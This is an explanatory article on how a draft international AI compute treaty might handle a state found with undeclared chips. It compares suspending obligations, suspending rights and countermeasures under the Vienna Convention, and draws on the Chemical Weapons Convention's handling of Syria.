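# Declaring a State in Non-Compliance with an AI Compute Treaty and Suspending Obligations

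## Compute treaties, licences and the meaning of suspension

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit or license the computing power used for artificial intelligence. None is known to be in force, but several groups have published drafts since 2023. Under any of these drafts, member states would eventually have to decide how to respond when an inspector, a satellite or an employee finds a data centre that another member never declared. They might suspend their own obligations, take away the offender's vote, cut off its supply of chips, or talk to it in private first. Their response would depend largely on the wording of the clause they signed.

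Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Engineers measure it either by the total arithmetic operations in a job, written as FLOP (floating-point operations), or by the number and speed of the chips, which indicate capacity. Anyone who knows the running time can convert one measure into the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common reference unit, need about a week to perform 10²² operations.

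Treaty drafters choose compute largely because they can count it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as quantities a verifier could measure. It also notes that few companies have computing power on the relevant scale. The expense helps too, since frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips and even a cluster of sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other possible targets of regulation are harder to measure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals since 2023, report the objections that model architecture is hard to quantify and that there is no standard measure of training data quality.

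Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They also cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. So a state could break a compute limit without building anything dangerous, or, after some years of better algorithms, build something dangerous while staying within it. Anyone deciding how severely to treat a breach has to take this into account.

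### The published drafts

Two of the main texts date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would have reserved large training runs for a joint international laboratory and prohibited the very largest. Scholefield and colleagues give the two thresholds as 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which drew partly on Bilge's text, would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those in a band below. Its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the thresholds. The draft doesn't set up an agency, but members would promise to negotiate one in good faith.

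Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who wanted to train above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fourth and strictest draft, by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. The draft is meant to postpone superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, gather most AI chips into monitored sites and restrict some research. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

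Researchers and advocates made these proposals, and no government has negotiated over them. Their coverage is also uneven. The review by Scholefield and colleagues discusses five processes for putting an agreement into practice (building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentivisation) but has no separate heading for the response to a proven breach.

### What a licence could cover

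A licence could attach to the chips, the building that houses them or the job they perform. The MIRI draft addresses all three, mostly through declaration and approval.

Any set of chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s must be kept in a facility that the state has declared. Smaller sets may stay where they are, provided their owners do not network them together or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. A state that plans to move AI chips must give the technical body fourteen days' notice and wait for its approval.

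The state files a register of every covered cluster within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and updates it at least every 90 days. The register lists locations, chip types, quantities and, where they exist, serial numbers. Inspectors must be able to visit the data centres.

Training runs carry the strictest conditions. Before starting a run above the lower threshold, the state must report it and give the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse.

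Unlicensed compute means chips, data centres or training runs that nobody declared or got approved, although a treaty required it. The term covers everything from a chip whose serial number is missing from a register to a secret training run at a military base. A state can correct some breaches afterwards, for example by declaring a hidden data centre and letting inspectors in, but declaring a finished training run does not remove the trained model it produced.

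### Why the state answers for the company

Private companies do most frontier AI development, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Drafters therefore have each state promise to control AI development on its territory. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a state undertakes not to conduct training runs above the limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Miotti would have each state prohibit both civilian and military development above the cap.

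A state then needs domestic law to meet its treaty obligations. Scher and colleagues cite two American examples. Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 to make American firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

The verb in the promise can affect whether a state is in breach when a company hides something from it. A government has arguably not "permitted" a training run that a company concealed from it. The MIRI draft requires a state that discovers such a run to report it to the technical body and halt it, and a government that did so promptly would have a good claim to be in compliance. But for chips, the same draft has each state *ensure* that every covered cluster is in a declared facility, which reads more like a guarantee of the result. A concealed cluster might therefore put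 the state in breach even if its officials knew nothing about it.

A company in one country can hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. In such a case, the MIRI draft's article on restricted research makes each state responsible for the part of the work done under its jurisdiction.

### The enforcement clause in five steps

A complete treaty clause on non-compliance would first define which acts count as a violation, so that everyone knows beforehand. The treaty's committee (drafts call it an Executive Council, a board or a commission) would then make a finding, which is a formal decision that a particular state has committed a violation. It would notify the other members, and perhaps the United Nations. Suspension would follow, and finally restoration, which ends the suspension and returns the rights or duties that it set aside.

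This clause combines parts of several texts. No known published draft both requires a committee to notify the members and then keeps obligations suspended, without a time limit, until the state resolves the matter.

The MIRI draft defines violations well. Besides setting numerical limits, it has the parties assume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks those limits is aimed at superintelligence. The committee therefore does not have to debate intentions, but it may still have to debate the facts. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the idea, Scher (2025) acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign from dangerous AI when checking compliance. To gather the facts, the draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call.

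The closest equivalent to the notification step is in a related treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under *Article III* of that text, the Executive Council reports compliance matters to a Conference of the Parties, which includes every member, for consideration. Under Miotti's proposal, a state that suspects a person or group of developing highly dangerous AI reports this directly to the UN Security Council rather than through a treaty committee.

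Under Miotti's draft, disputing states consult and settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means. Articles I to XII contain no procedure for finding a state in non-compliance and no provision for suspending obligations. Members of the MIRI agreement commit to a dispute resolution process meant to keep "Protective Actions" to a minimum. The main text of Scher and colleagues' paper describes enforcement that begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project.

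### Three meanings of suspension

The phrase "suspending obligations" causes most of the trouble in the composite clause because it is ambiguous. It can mean that the other parties need no longer perform the treaty towards the violator but still perform it among themselves. It can also mean that the treaty stops for everybody. Or a drafter may mean that the violator loses its rights, such as a vote, a council seat or access to chips, but stays bound by all its duties. This last meaning is properly called a suspension of rights, but people easily blur the difference when they talk loosely about "suspending" a state.

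Norland is an invented state that has joined a treaty much like the MIRI draft. In February, inspectors find a warehouse of chips, equivalent to 5,000 H100s, that Norland never declared. In March, the committee finds Norland in non-compliance, notifies the members and suspends obligations under the treaty until Norland resolves the matter.

If that decision suspends the treaty for every member, it also releases Norland. Norland no longer has to declare the warehouse, report its training runs or admit inspectors, so hiding the chips, which was a breach in February, is lawful in April. At half their rated speed, those chips would perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a single run, in under five days. The committee could not easily tell when to end the suspension, because the right to inspect the warehouse is suspended too. Meanwhile, the members that kept the rules no longer owe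 one another any obligations under the treaty, because of a breach that none of them committed.

Releasing members only from their duties to Norland avoids some of this. They could stop sending it chips or sharing technical information with it, while their duties to each other continued. But a training cap protects all the members at once, so a member that trains a model above the cap in response to Norland also exceeds it with respect to everyone else. Under the general law of treaties, which sets its own conditions for suspension after a material breach, a suspension between two parties normally releases both of them in their dealings with each other, so a drafter who wants Norland to stay bound has to write that into the treaty. In a treaty with only two members, as a first American–Chinese agreement might be, release towards the non-compliant member is the same as release towards everyone.

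If the committee suspends Norland's rights, Norland must still declare the warehouse and open it, but it has less say and fewer benefits until it does. This works only if membership brings something worth keeping. The MIRI draft gives members a lot to lose, because Article I reserves to them the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. If a treaty contained only prohibitions, the committee would have little to withdraw besides a vote.

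A state can also face enforcement after its treaty duties have ended. Under *Article XV* of the text on the book's website, members may still take Protective Actions against a state that has withdrawn from the treaty if there is credible evidence of work on superintelligence.

An order to pause a training run does not change the state's obligations, though people may well call it a suspension. The MIRI draft's technical body can give such an order when monitoring reveals worrying behaviour in a model, and so could the safety institutes in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

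### Where diplomacy stands

As of 21 November 2026, governments were far from adopting a clause of this kind. The one binding AI treaty they can look to is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) treats it as a landmark because, unlike earlier soft-law instruments, it places legal obligations on the states that ratify it. The convention does not license compute. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* notes that the text details no particular sanctions for a government's non-compliance and exempts activities that protect national security. That exemption would make a compute treaty almost useless, since secret military data centres are what the other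 parties would worry about.

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026).

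The incident channel only slightly resembles the notification step in the five-step clause. A government would use the channel to warn the other about an accident or an attack, whereas in the notification step a committee tells the members that one of them has broken the rules. Even to set up this modest channel, both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, according to Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The experts whom VOA interviewed did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance.

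US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US aimed to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, and exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He also stressed that the US and China would go on competing, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department moved to deny China compute by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected.

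Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state-media account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No formal session of the dialogue had been reported by 21 November, and none of these accounts mentions a limit on compute. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with AI chips and export controls still in dispute.

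## The case for releasing the other parties from their obligations

Each state in a compute treaty gives up training runs that might make it richer or stronger, in exchange for the others doing the same. If one state turns out to have a secret data centre, the rest have kept their promises without getting all the restraint they were promised in return. Supporters of reciprocal suspension would release those states from some or all of their treaty obligations until the violator returned to compliance.

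The principle is much older than AI. The commentary in the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), written by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, says that no one can call on a party to perform a treaty that the other party is failing to perform. Belgium had relied on a similar principle in 1937, in a dispute with the Netherlands over water from the river Meuse. It claimed a right to suspend one provision, alleging that the Dutch had broken that provision first. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no Dutch breach, so it did not have to rule on Belgium's claim.

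Fairness is probably the lesser part of the argument. A government can defend a cap on its own training if it believes its rivals accept the cap too, but it will struggle to defend the cap at home once it knows that one of them is training in secret. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the strictest of the published drafts, reports a common worry that countries would give up a lead only to be overtaken by less cautious ones outside the agreement. A member that cheats is arguably worse, since the other members may have been selling it chips. A right of release might also bring in states that would otherwise refuse to sign.

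The prospect of releasing the other parties can also deter cheating. A state that wants its rivals to restrain themselves has a reason to comply if it expects them to abandon their restraint when they catch it cheating. Each state can carry out this threat in its own interest, without a court or police force. The 1966 commentary records that some jurists wanted a broad right to abandon a broken treaty because the world had no effective way to make states keep their treaties. Others feared that a state would allege a trivial or invented breach as a pretext for escaping a treaty it had come to dislike. The resulting law is a compromise between these views.

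### What Article 60 allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 contains the general rules. The United States has never ratified it, but American officials have long treated most of it as a statement of existing law. The document that presented the convention to the U.S. Senate, also titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, already described it as the generally recognised guide to treaty law and practice, although it was not yet in force.

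A state can suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or under the Convention. Two of the available grounds are of little use here. The parties can suspend the treaty by unanimous consent, but that would require the consent of Norland, the invented state with 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. Some of the parties can also agree to suspend provisions among themselves, if this doesn't affect the other parties' rights and is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An agreement among some parties to ignore a training cap would violate both conditions.

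The remaining ground is breach, which must be *material* under Article 60. This means that a state has either repudiated the treaty without a legal basis or violated a provision essential to its object or purpose. The Commission preferred "material" to "fundamental" because a party may have joined only because of provisions that look secondary. In a compute treaty, these include the duties to declare chips and admit inspectors, which don't themselves limit training but without which few governments would accept a limit. A serious breach of the reporting rules could therefore be material even if nobody had yet trained anything.

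In a treaty with two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, or to terminate it. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do the same by unanimous agreement, either between themselves and the violator or among all parties. The violator has no vote, but any other party can block the decision. In a treaty with the near-universal membership that Scher and colleagues hope for, Norland would need only one friendly state to do so.

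A party specially affected by the breach can act alone, but it can suspend the treaty only between itself and the violator. A country might claim to be specially affected if Norland had used its hidden chips to attack that country's networks. In most cases of unlicensed compute, it would be hard to single out one victim.

Article 60(2)(c) is the most important rule for compute. It applies if the treaty is of such a character that a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance. After such a breach, any party other than the violator can suspend the treaty for itself without the others' agreement.

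### A rule written for disarmament

The Commission added this rule after governments raised the problem of disarmament treaties. Suppose Norland and two neighbours, Estmark and Sudria, have all promised not to build missiles, and Norland builds some. Estmark can't suspend its promise to Norland alone, because any missile it builds would also break its promise to Sudria. The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explain that the ordinary rules would leave a state in this position to choose between risking its security and breaching the treaty itself. The Commission concluded that such a state must be free to suspend the treaty in its relations with all the other parties.

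If Estmark suspends the treaty for itself, it owes nothing to Norland or Sudria, and they owe nothing to Estmark. Norland and Sudria still owe each other full performance. Sudria, which has done nothing wrong, therefore loses Estmark's restraint because of what Norland did. The Commission knew that suspension could hurt other parties, and it limited the remedy for a single specially affected state partly to protect their interests. For disarmament treaties, it gave more weight to the exposed state's need to defend itself.

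As with a missile ban, a state that breaches a training cap breaches it towards every member. Article XII of the MIRI draft would also help lawyers make the case, because in it the parties recognise that the development of superintelligence anywhere on earth would threaten all of them. A party that had agreed to this would find it hard to argue afterwards that the treaty wasn't of the required character.

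Whether a particular breach is serious enough is harder to settle. A laboratory with seventeen undeclared, networked H100 chips, one above the limit, would violate the MIRI draft, but this would hardly change any other party's position. Norland's 5,000 chips are more serious, but how serious depends largely on how long they have been running. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download either model. A five-day run on Norland's chips would just pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but with similar methods it would probably give Norland nothing that its rivals lacked. After a year the same chips would have performed about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, eighty times the limit, and Norland might have a model that the compliant states had denied themselves.

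The case for a radical change looks strong if the training run was long and weak if it was short, but inspectors may not know which it was on the day they open the warehouse. Ceylon raised a more general form of this problem in 1967, when it warned that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material. Its warning appears in comments on the draft article collected by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states for legal consultation.

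### Notice, objection and delay

Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend its obligations must first notify the other parties in writing, stating what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects in that time, it can suspend its obligations by sending the others a formal instrument. The state can also revoke its notice at any point before the suspension takes effect, so the waiting period gives the violator a last chance to return to compliance.

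Norland's chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations during the three-month wait, which is twenty times the limit for a single run. A hidden cluster of that size would seem to qualify for the "special urgency" exception, which shortens the wait, but the Convention doesn't define the phrase. Even under the exception, the state must give notice, and others may object.

Norland would object. The parties must then look for a solution by the peaceful means listed in the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they haven't found one within twelve months, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. The parties have 60 days to appoint four conciliators, who have another 60 days to choose a fifth as chairman, and this commission has a year to report. If everybody used the full time, the process would take about two years and four months from the objection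 and end in non-binding recommendations.

In practice, a state that felt threatened would probably not wait that long. Under the Convention, a state that has given no notice can still give it later, in answer to another party that demands performance or accuses it of a violation. The threatened state could therefore stop performing and raise Norland's breach when another party complained, but it would then have to defend its own conduct without having followed the normal procedure.

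Waiting in silence is also risky. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to rely on a breach if, once it knows the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty remains in operation or acquiesces in this by its conduct. A government that learned of the warehouse from its spies and said nothing for two years, perhaps to protect a source, might lose its claim.

### What suspension leaves in place

Under Article 72, suspension releases the parties concerned from performing the treaty in their dealings with each other, but only while the suspension lasts. It doesn't otherwise affect the legal relations the treaty established, so the treaty remains in existence and no one has to ratify it again. States must also still meet any obligations they have under other international law.

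During the suspension, the parties must refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. This duty could be important for compute, though its scope is unclear. Dismantling the inspection equipment at a data centre would surely breach it, and perhaps scattering chips among secret sites where inspectors could never account for them again would too. Training a model above the cap is a harder case. The suspension permits the training run, but the model will still exist when the suspension ends, and that may make the other states unwilling to resume the treaty.

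### Countermeasures

A state can also respond under the general law of state responsibility, which covers breaches of any international obligation, not only treaties. The main text, the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), allows an injured state to take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses because they are meant to make another state return to compliance. One way to qualify as injured is to belong to a group to which the violator owed the obligation, if the breach radically changes the position of all the others with respect to further performance. Article 60 sets nearly the same test, so a breach that met one would probably meet the other.

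A suspended obligation temporarily stops applying, whereas a countermeasure only excuses the state taking it for not performing an obligation that remains in force (International Law Commission, 2001, commentary). If its neighbours took countermeasures, Norland would therefore still owe everyone a declaration and an inspection. If they suspended the whole treaty towards Norland instead, it would owe them neither while the suspension lasted.

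In return for this advantage, the state accepts tight limits. A countermeasure can't involve force. It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Under Article 51 of the United Nations text, it must also be commensurate with the injury. Before acting, the injured state must demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It must suspend the measure if the violation has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. If the state was wrong about the violation, it may itself be liable.

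The most serious limit on countermeasures under a compute treaty is that they excuse a breach only toward the violator. If Estmark responded to Norland's violation by training a model above the cap, it would also break its promise to Sudria, and the law of countermeasures would not excuse that. Estmark could withhold what it owed Norland individually, such as technical help or approval of a chip sale. To exceed the cap lawfully, it would need to rely on Article 60(2)(c) or a clause in the compute treaty.

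A countermeasure doesn't have to copy the violation either. The International Law Commission refused to require this, partly because such a rule would favour a state that committed outrages its victims were unwilling to imitate. It added that a measure connected with the obligation breached is more likely to be proportionate. Chip sales are closely connected with a compute cap, and stopping them doesn't require anyone to train a dangerous model.

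Some responses need no legal excuse. If a state never promised to sell chips to Norland or give it aid, it can stop doing so whenever it likes. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts *retorsion*. The MIRI draft has a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips within member states but none for sales of the machines that make them. A member might therefore have to justify under the treaty a refusal to sell Norland chips, but probably not a refusal to sell it a lithography machine.

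### What a treaty's own clause can change

Almost all of these rules are defaults. Article 60 doesn't override any treaty provision that applies in the event of a breach, and the effects in Article 72 follow only if the treaty doesn't provide otherwise. The drafters of a compute treaty could therefore let a committee decide by majority vote, so that a single ally of the violator couldn't block a suspension. They could name the breaches that count as material, perhaps an undeclared cluster above a fixed size, and shorten the three-month notice period to a week. They could also specify which duties are suspended, for whom and for how long, and keep the violator bound throughout.

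According to the Commission, a treaty provision that forbids suspending an obligation under any circumstances also rules out countermeasures that involve not performing it. Members could agree, for example, that inspections must continue whatever else happens.

The MIRI draft comes closest of any published text to having such a clause, but it doesn't release anyone. Under Article XI, once the Executive Council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". All four are directed at the violator. The list isn't exhaustive, but the Council's power is to prevent dangerous AI activities or to reprimand, and letting the other members train larger models would hardly do either.

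The MIRI agreement's list of responses to a violation doesn't exclude Article 60, which may leave a gap. A member that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, either move its large chip clusters out of the country into approved hands or make them permanently inoperable. But after a serious breach by Norland, another member might invoke Article 60's radical-change rule and free itself in three months or less, with all its chips intact. A state that already wanted to leave would find this route much more attractive. If the drafters didn't intend this, they would have to state that the treaty's own remedies are the only ones.

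### Deterrence as a repeated game

A simple repeated game shows when deterrence works. In each round, two states each choose to comply or cheat. While both comply, each receives a payoff *c* per round. A state that cheats receives a higher payoff *d* for that round. With probability *q*, the other side detects the cheating and permanently suspends the treaty from the next round on, and both then receive a payoff *p*, which is lower than *c*. Otherwise, the game continues as before. The weight a state gives to the next round relative to the current one is *r*, which is between 0 and 1.

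By cheating once, a state gains *d − c* now. If caught, it loses *c − p* in every later round. Those later rounds count for *r*, then *r²*, then *r³* and so on, which add up to *r*/(1 − *r*). The expected loss is therefore *q*(*c − p*) × *r*/(1 − *r*). Compliance holds if this is at least as large as the gain, and multiplying both sides by 1 − *r* gives the condition:

*r q* (*c − p*) ≥ (*d − c*)(1 − *r*)

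With the illustrative values *c* = 3, *d* = 5, *p* = 1 and *r* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the left-hand side is 1.8*q*, so *q* must be at least about 0.11. An inspectorate that caught a cheat in one round out of nine would be enough. The next table changes *d* and *r* and keeps *c* and *p* the same.

| Payoff from cheating (*d*) | Weight on the next round (*r*) | Chance of detection needed per round |
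|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| 22 | 0.9 | Even certain detection is too little |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The threat of suspension deters cheating well when the temptation is modest but poorly when it is large. At *d* = 20, inspectors have to catch almost every violation in the round it happens. Above 21, no inspectorate is good enough to deter cheating, because the cheat gains more in one round than it can lose in all the rounds that follow. Some governments may put superintelligence in that range. If a state thinks one undetected year of training could give it a decisive military or economic lead, the threat that its rivals will later resume their own training will do little to deter it.

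A decisive lead would also undermine the game's assumption that the cheat's payoff falls to *p* after detection. A state that is already far enough ahead may not suffer that loss, because its rivals' new freedom to train comes too late to matter. In that case, a high detection rate helps only if the cheating is detected before the state gains such a lead.

The bottom two rows of the table matter for a similar reason, since a low *r* can mean either that a government is impatient or that it doubts there will be many more rounds. If leaders expect the technology to disrupt the arrangement within a few years, future cooperation is worth less to them today, and deterring even a small temptation to cheat requires near-certain detection.

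If an unrestrained race would be a catastrophe for a state, so that *p* is −20 instead of 1 while *d* stays at 20, the detection rate needed falls from 0.94 to about 0.08, because the cheat has much more to lose. But a state that carries out the suspension also gets −20. A government that believed in those payoffs would be reluctant to suspend, and a rival that knew this might not believe the threat. Governments have suspended the CFE, INF and New START treaties, which covered conventional forces, intermediate-range missiles and long-range nuclear weapons, but none of those suspensions meant certain disaster for the state that chose it.

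Mistaken findings also do harm. Suppose the committee wrongly finds a violation in one round out of twenty. If suspension is permanent, a treaty that everyone is keeping will then end after twenty rounds on average. With the payoffs of the first example, this cuts the total value of complying by about a fifth, from 30 to just under 24.

### Punishing the states that complied

A real treaty may have a hundred members rather than the game's two. When Estmark and Norland are the only members, releasing Estmark hurts only Estmark itself and Norland, which cheated. In a larger treaty, releasing one state deprives all the others of its restraint, even though most of them have kept their promises. They may then feel obliged to free themselves too, and each can use the same legal route, so one warehouse could start the race that the treaty existed to prevent.

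The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants such a treaty to succeed, describes how states might abandon one even without a clause on suspension. A state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it may try to do so. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they have chips of their own and aren't certain of stopping it, they may abandon the agreement and join the race. This is a prediction, which the team offers as one of several dangers that its agreement has to manage. A right of release would make it lawful for those other states to join the race.

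Lobbying by firms gives new grounds for the old fear that governments will use a breach as a pretext to escape their obligations. According to the same post, firms would lobby against joining the agreement where it would reduce their profits. Firms already bound by it could lobby in much the same way to get out. If any material breach abroad lifts the cap at home, a government under that pressure has an interest in finding a breach and exaggerating it.

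How damaging all this seems depends on what the treaty is for. If the danger is that a rival gains an advantage, matching the rival restores the balance, and release makes sense for the same reason that rearmament did in the Commission's example. If the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligent system, a second project doesn't protect anyone from the first and adds another chance of the same disaster. The MIRI team holds the second view, which may explain why its draft has no release clause. A government that holds the first view would find that omission hard to accept. The two views call for different clauses, and the United States and China might well sign the same treaty while disagreeing about the danger.

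Defenders of release can reply that members might suspend only the obligations they owe the violator, which would leave the cap in place but let them cut off the violator's chip supply. This could hurt the violator because, according to the post, TSMC makes almost all of the processors and the Dutch company ASML is the sole source of the most advanced lithography machines. The post also notes that chips wear out and grow obsolete, so a state without new supplies slowly loses capacity. But because the loss is slow, Norland would still have its 5,000 chips for the next year. The remedy is also much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, than against a small importer.

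The parties could also suspend only some duties for everyone, which Article 60 permits by allowing suspension "in whole or in part". The most promising version relaxes the training limit but keeps declarations and inspections in force. Members might, for instance, be allowed to train models as large as the one Norland trained, but no larger, and only in monitored facilities. They could then match the violator while still monitoring one another. This seems considerably better than general release for those who fear a rival's advantage, because no member has to guess how far the others have gone. It does not help those who fear the models themselves, and it requires a fairly accurate estimate of what Norland did.

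If the suspension had a fixed term, the treaty would resume on a known date without a new vote, and a mistaken finding would interrupt the agreement for a few rounds instead of ending it. But shorter suspensions deter cheating less. In the first example above, permanent suspension needed a detection rate of 0.11 to deter cheating, while a suspension of five rounds needs about 0.27 and one of three rounds about 0.41. A suspension of one round would not make cheating unprofitable even if detection were certain.

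A fixed term also suits some duties better than others. Chip exports can stop for six months and resume much as before, but a release from the training cap has lasting effects, because each member may finish the six months with a new model above the limit. The clause would have to specify what happens to those models, perhaps by requiring their owners to delete them or hand them to the treaty's technical body. A state that had just spent heavily on such a model would then have a reason to oppose the treaty's return.

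## The case for keeping the violator bound and suspending its rights

People who fear the models themselves more than a rival's lead would never release any state from the training cap, however serious the breach. They would keep Norland bound by the cap and penalize it by suspending the benefits it gets from membership.

States already keep some weapons bans in force after a violation. When Syria's air force dropped sarin on a town in 2017, the other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention kept their own ban in place. Under a related exception in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach doesn't entitle states to suspend provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character. A compute treaty probably wouldn't count as humanitarian, so its drafters would have to write such a rule into the text.

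If every state stays bound, those that kept the rules keep the treaty's protection, and no state can escape its own obligations by exaggerating another's breach. Inspectors can still enter the violator's facilities. The penalty is also fairly easy to undo, since the committee can restore a vote or let chip deliveries resume if it turns out to be wrong. If it had lifted the limits on training instead, nobody could be sure of deleting every copy of the models trained in the meantime.

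### Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The main working example is Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Convention. Its 193 member states meet in a Conference of the States Parties, a smaller Executive Council considers doubts about compliance, and a Technical Secretariat carries out inspections.

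Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the Council normally starts by asking the state to correct the problem within a specified time. If the state misses the deadline, the Council can recommend that the Conference restrict or suspend the state's "rights and privileges under this Convention". The Conference can decline. If it agrees, the suspension lasts until the state does what is needed to meet its obligations.

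The penalty is triggered by the missed deadline, not the original violation. This makes the Conference's decision fairly simple, since it is easier to establish that a state failed to declare a factory within 90 days than why it hid the factory. It also lets a state that corrects the problem in time keep all its rights. That seems reasonable when a ministry forgot to register a data centre, but it would be much too lenient if a state had finished a forbidden training run and then declared it on day 89.

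Article XII also lets the Conference recommend that members act together against a state whose prohibited activities may seriously damage the Convention's object and purpose. The Conference could in principle take this step first, because it doesn't depend on a missed deadline. But the Conference can only recommend measures, and each member decides what to do under its own laws. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must also bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every state.

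The OPCW can't expel a member, as Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* notes. This is consistent with the case for keeping the violator bound, since an expelled state would no longer have to submit declarations or accept inspections.

### What happened to Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and Western governments threatened military strikes. According to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026), Syria agreed to join under American and Russian pressure and so averted the strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. AP (2026) reports that the OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there were another 100 sites.

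The attacks continued. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations found Syrian forces responsible for three attacks with toxic chemicals in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In 2018 the Conference told the Secretariat to identify perpetrators itself, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah within a week in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital on 25 March. The sarin attacks affected at least 16 people on 24 March and at least 60 on 30 March, and the chlorine attack affected at least 30.

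On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used in the Ltamenah attacks and all the chemical weapons it still held, and to resolve the outstanding questions about its original declaration. On 14 October the director-general reported that Syria had done none of these things.

The Conference voted on 21 April 2021. Britain, France, the United States and 43 other members had proposed the suspension, which passed by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the German broadcaster DW. Abstentions didn't count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the decision passed with the votes of fewer than half of the 193 members. According to a United Nations meeting record, Russia later complained in the Security Council that Western states had broken a longstanding practice of consensus.

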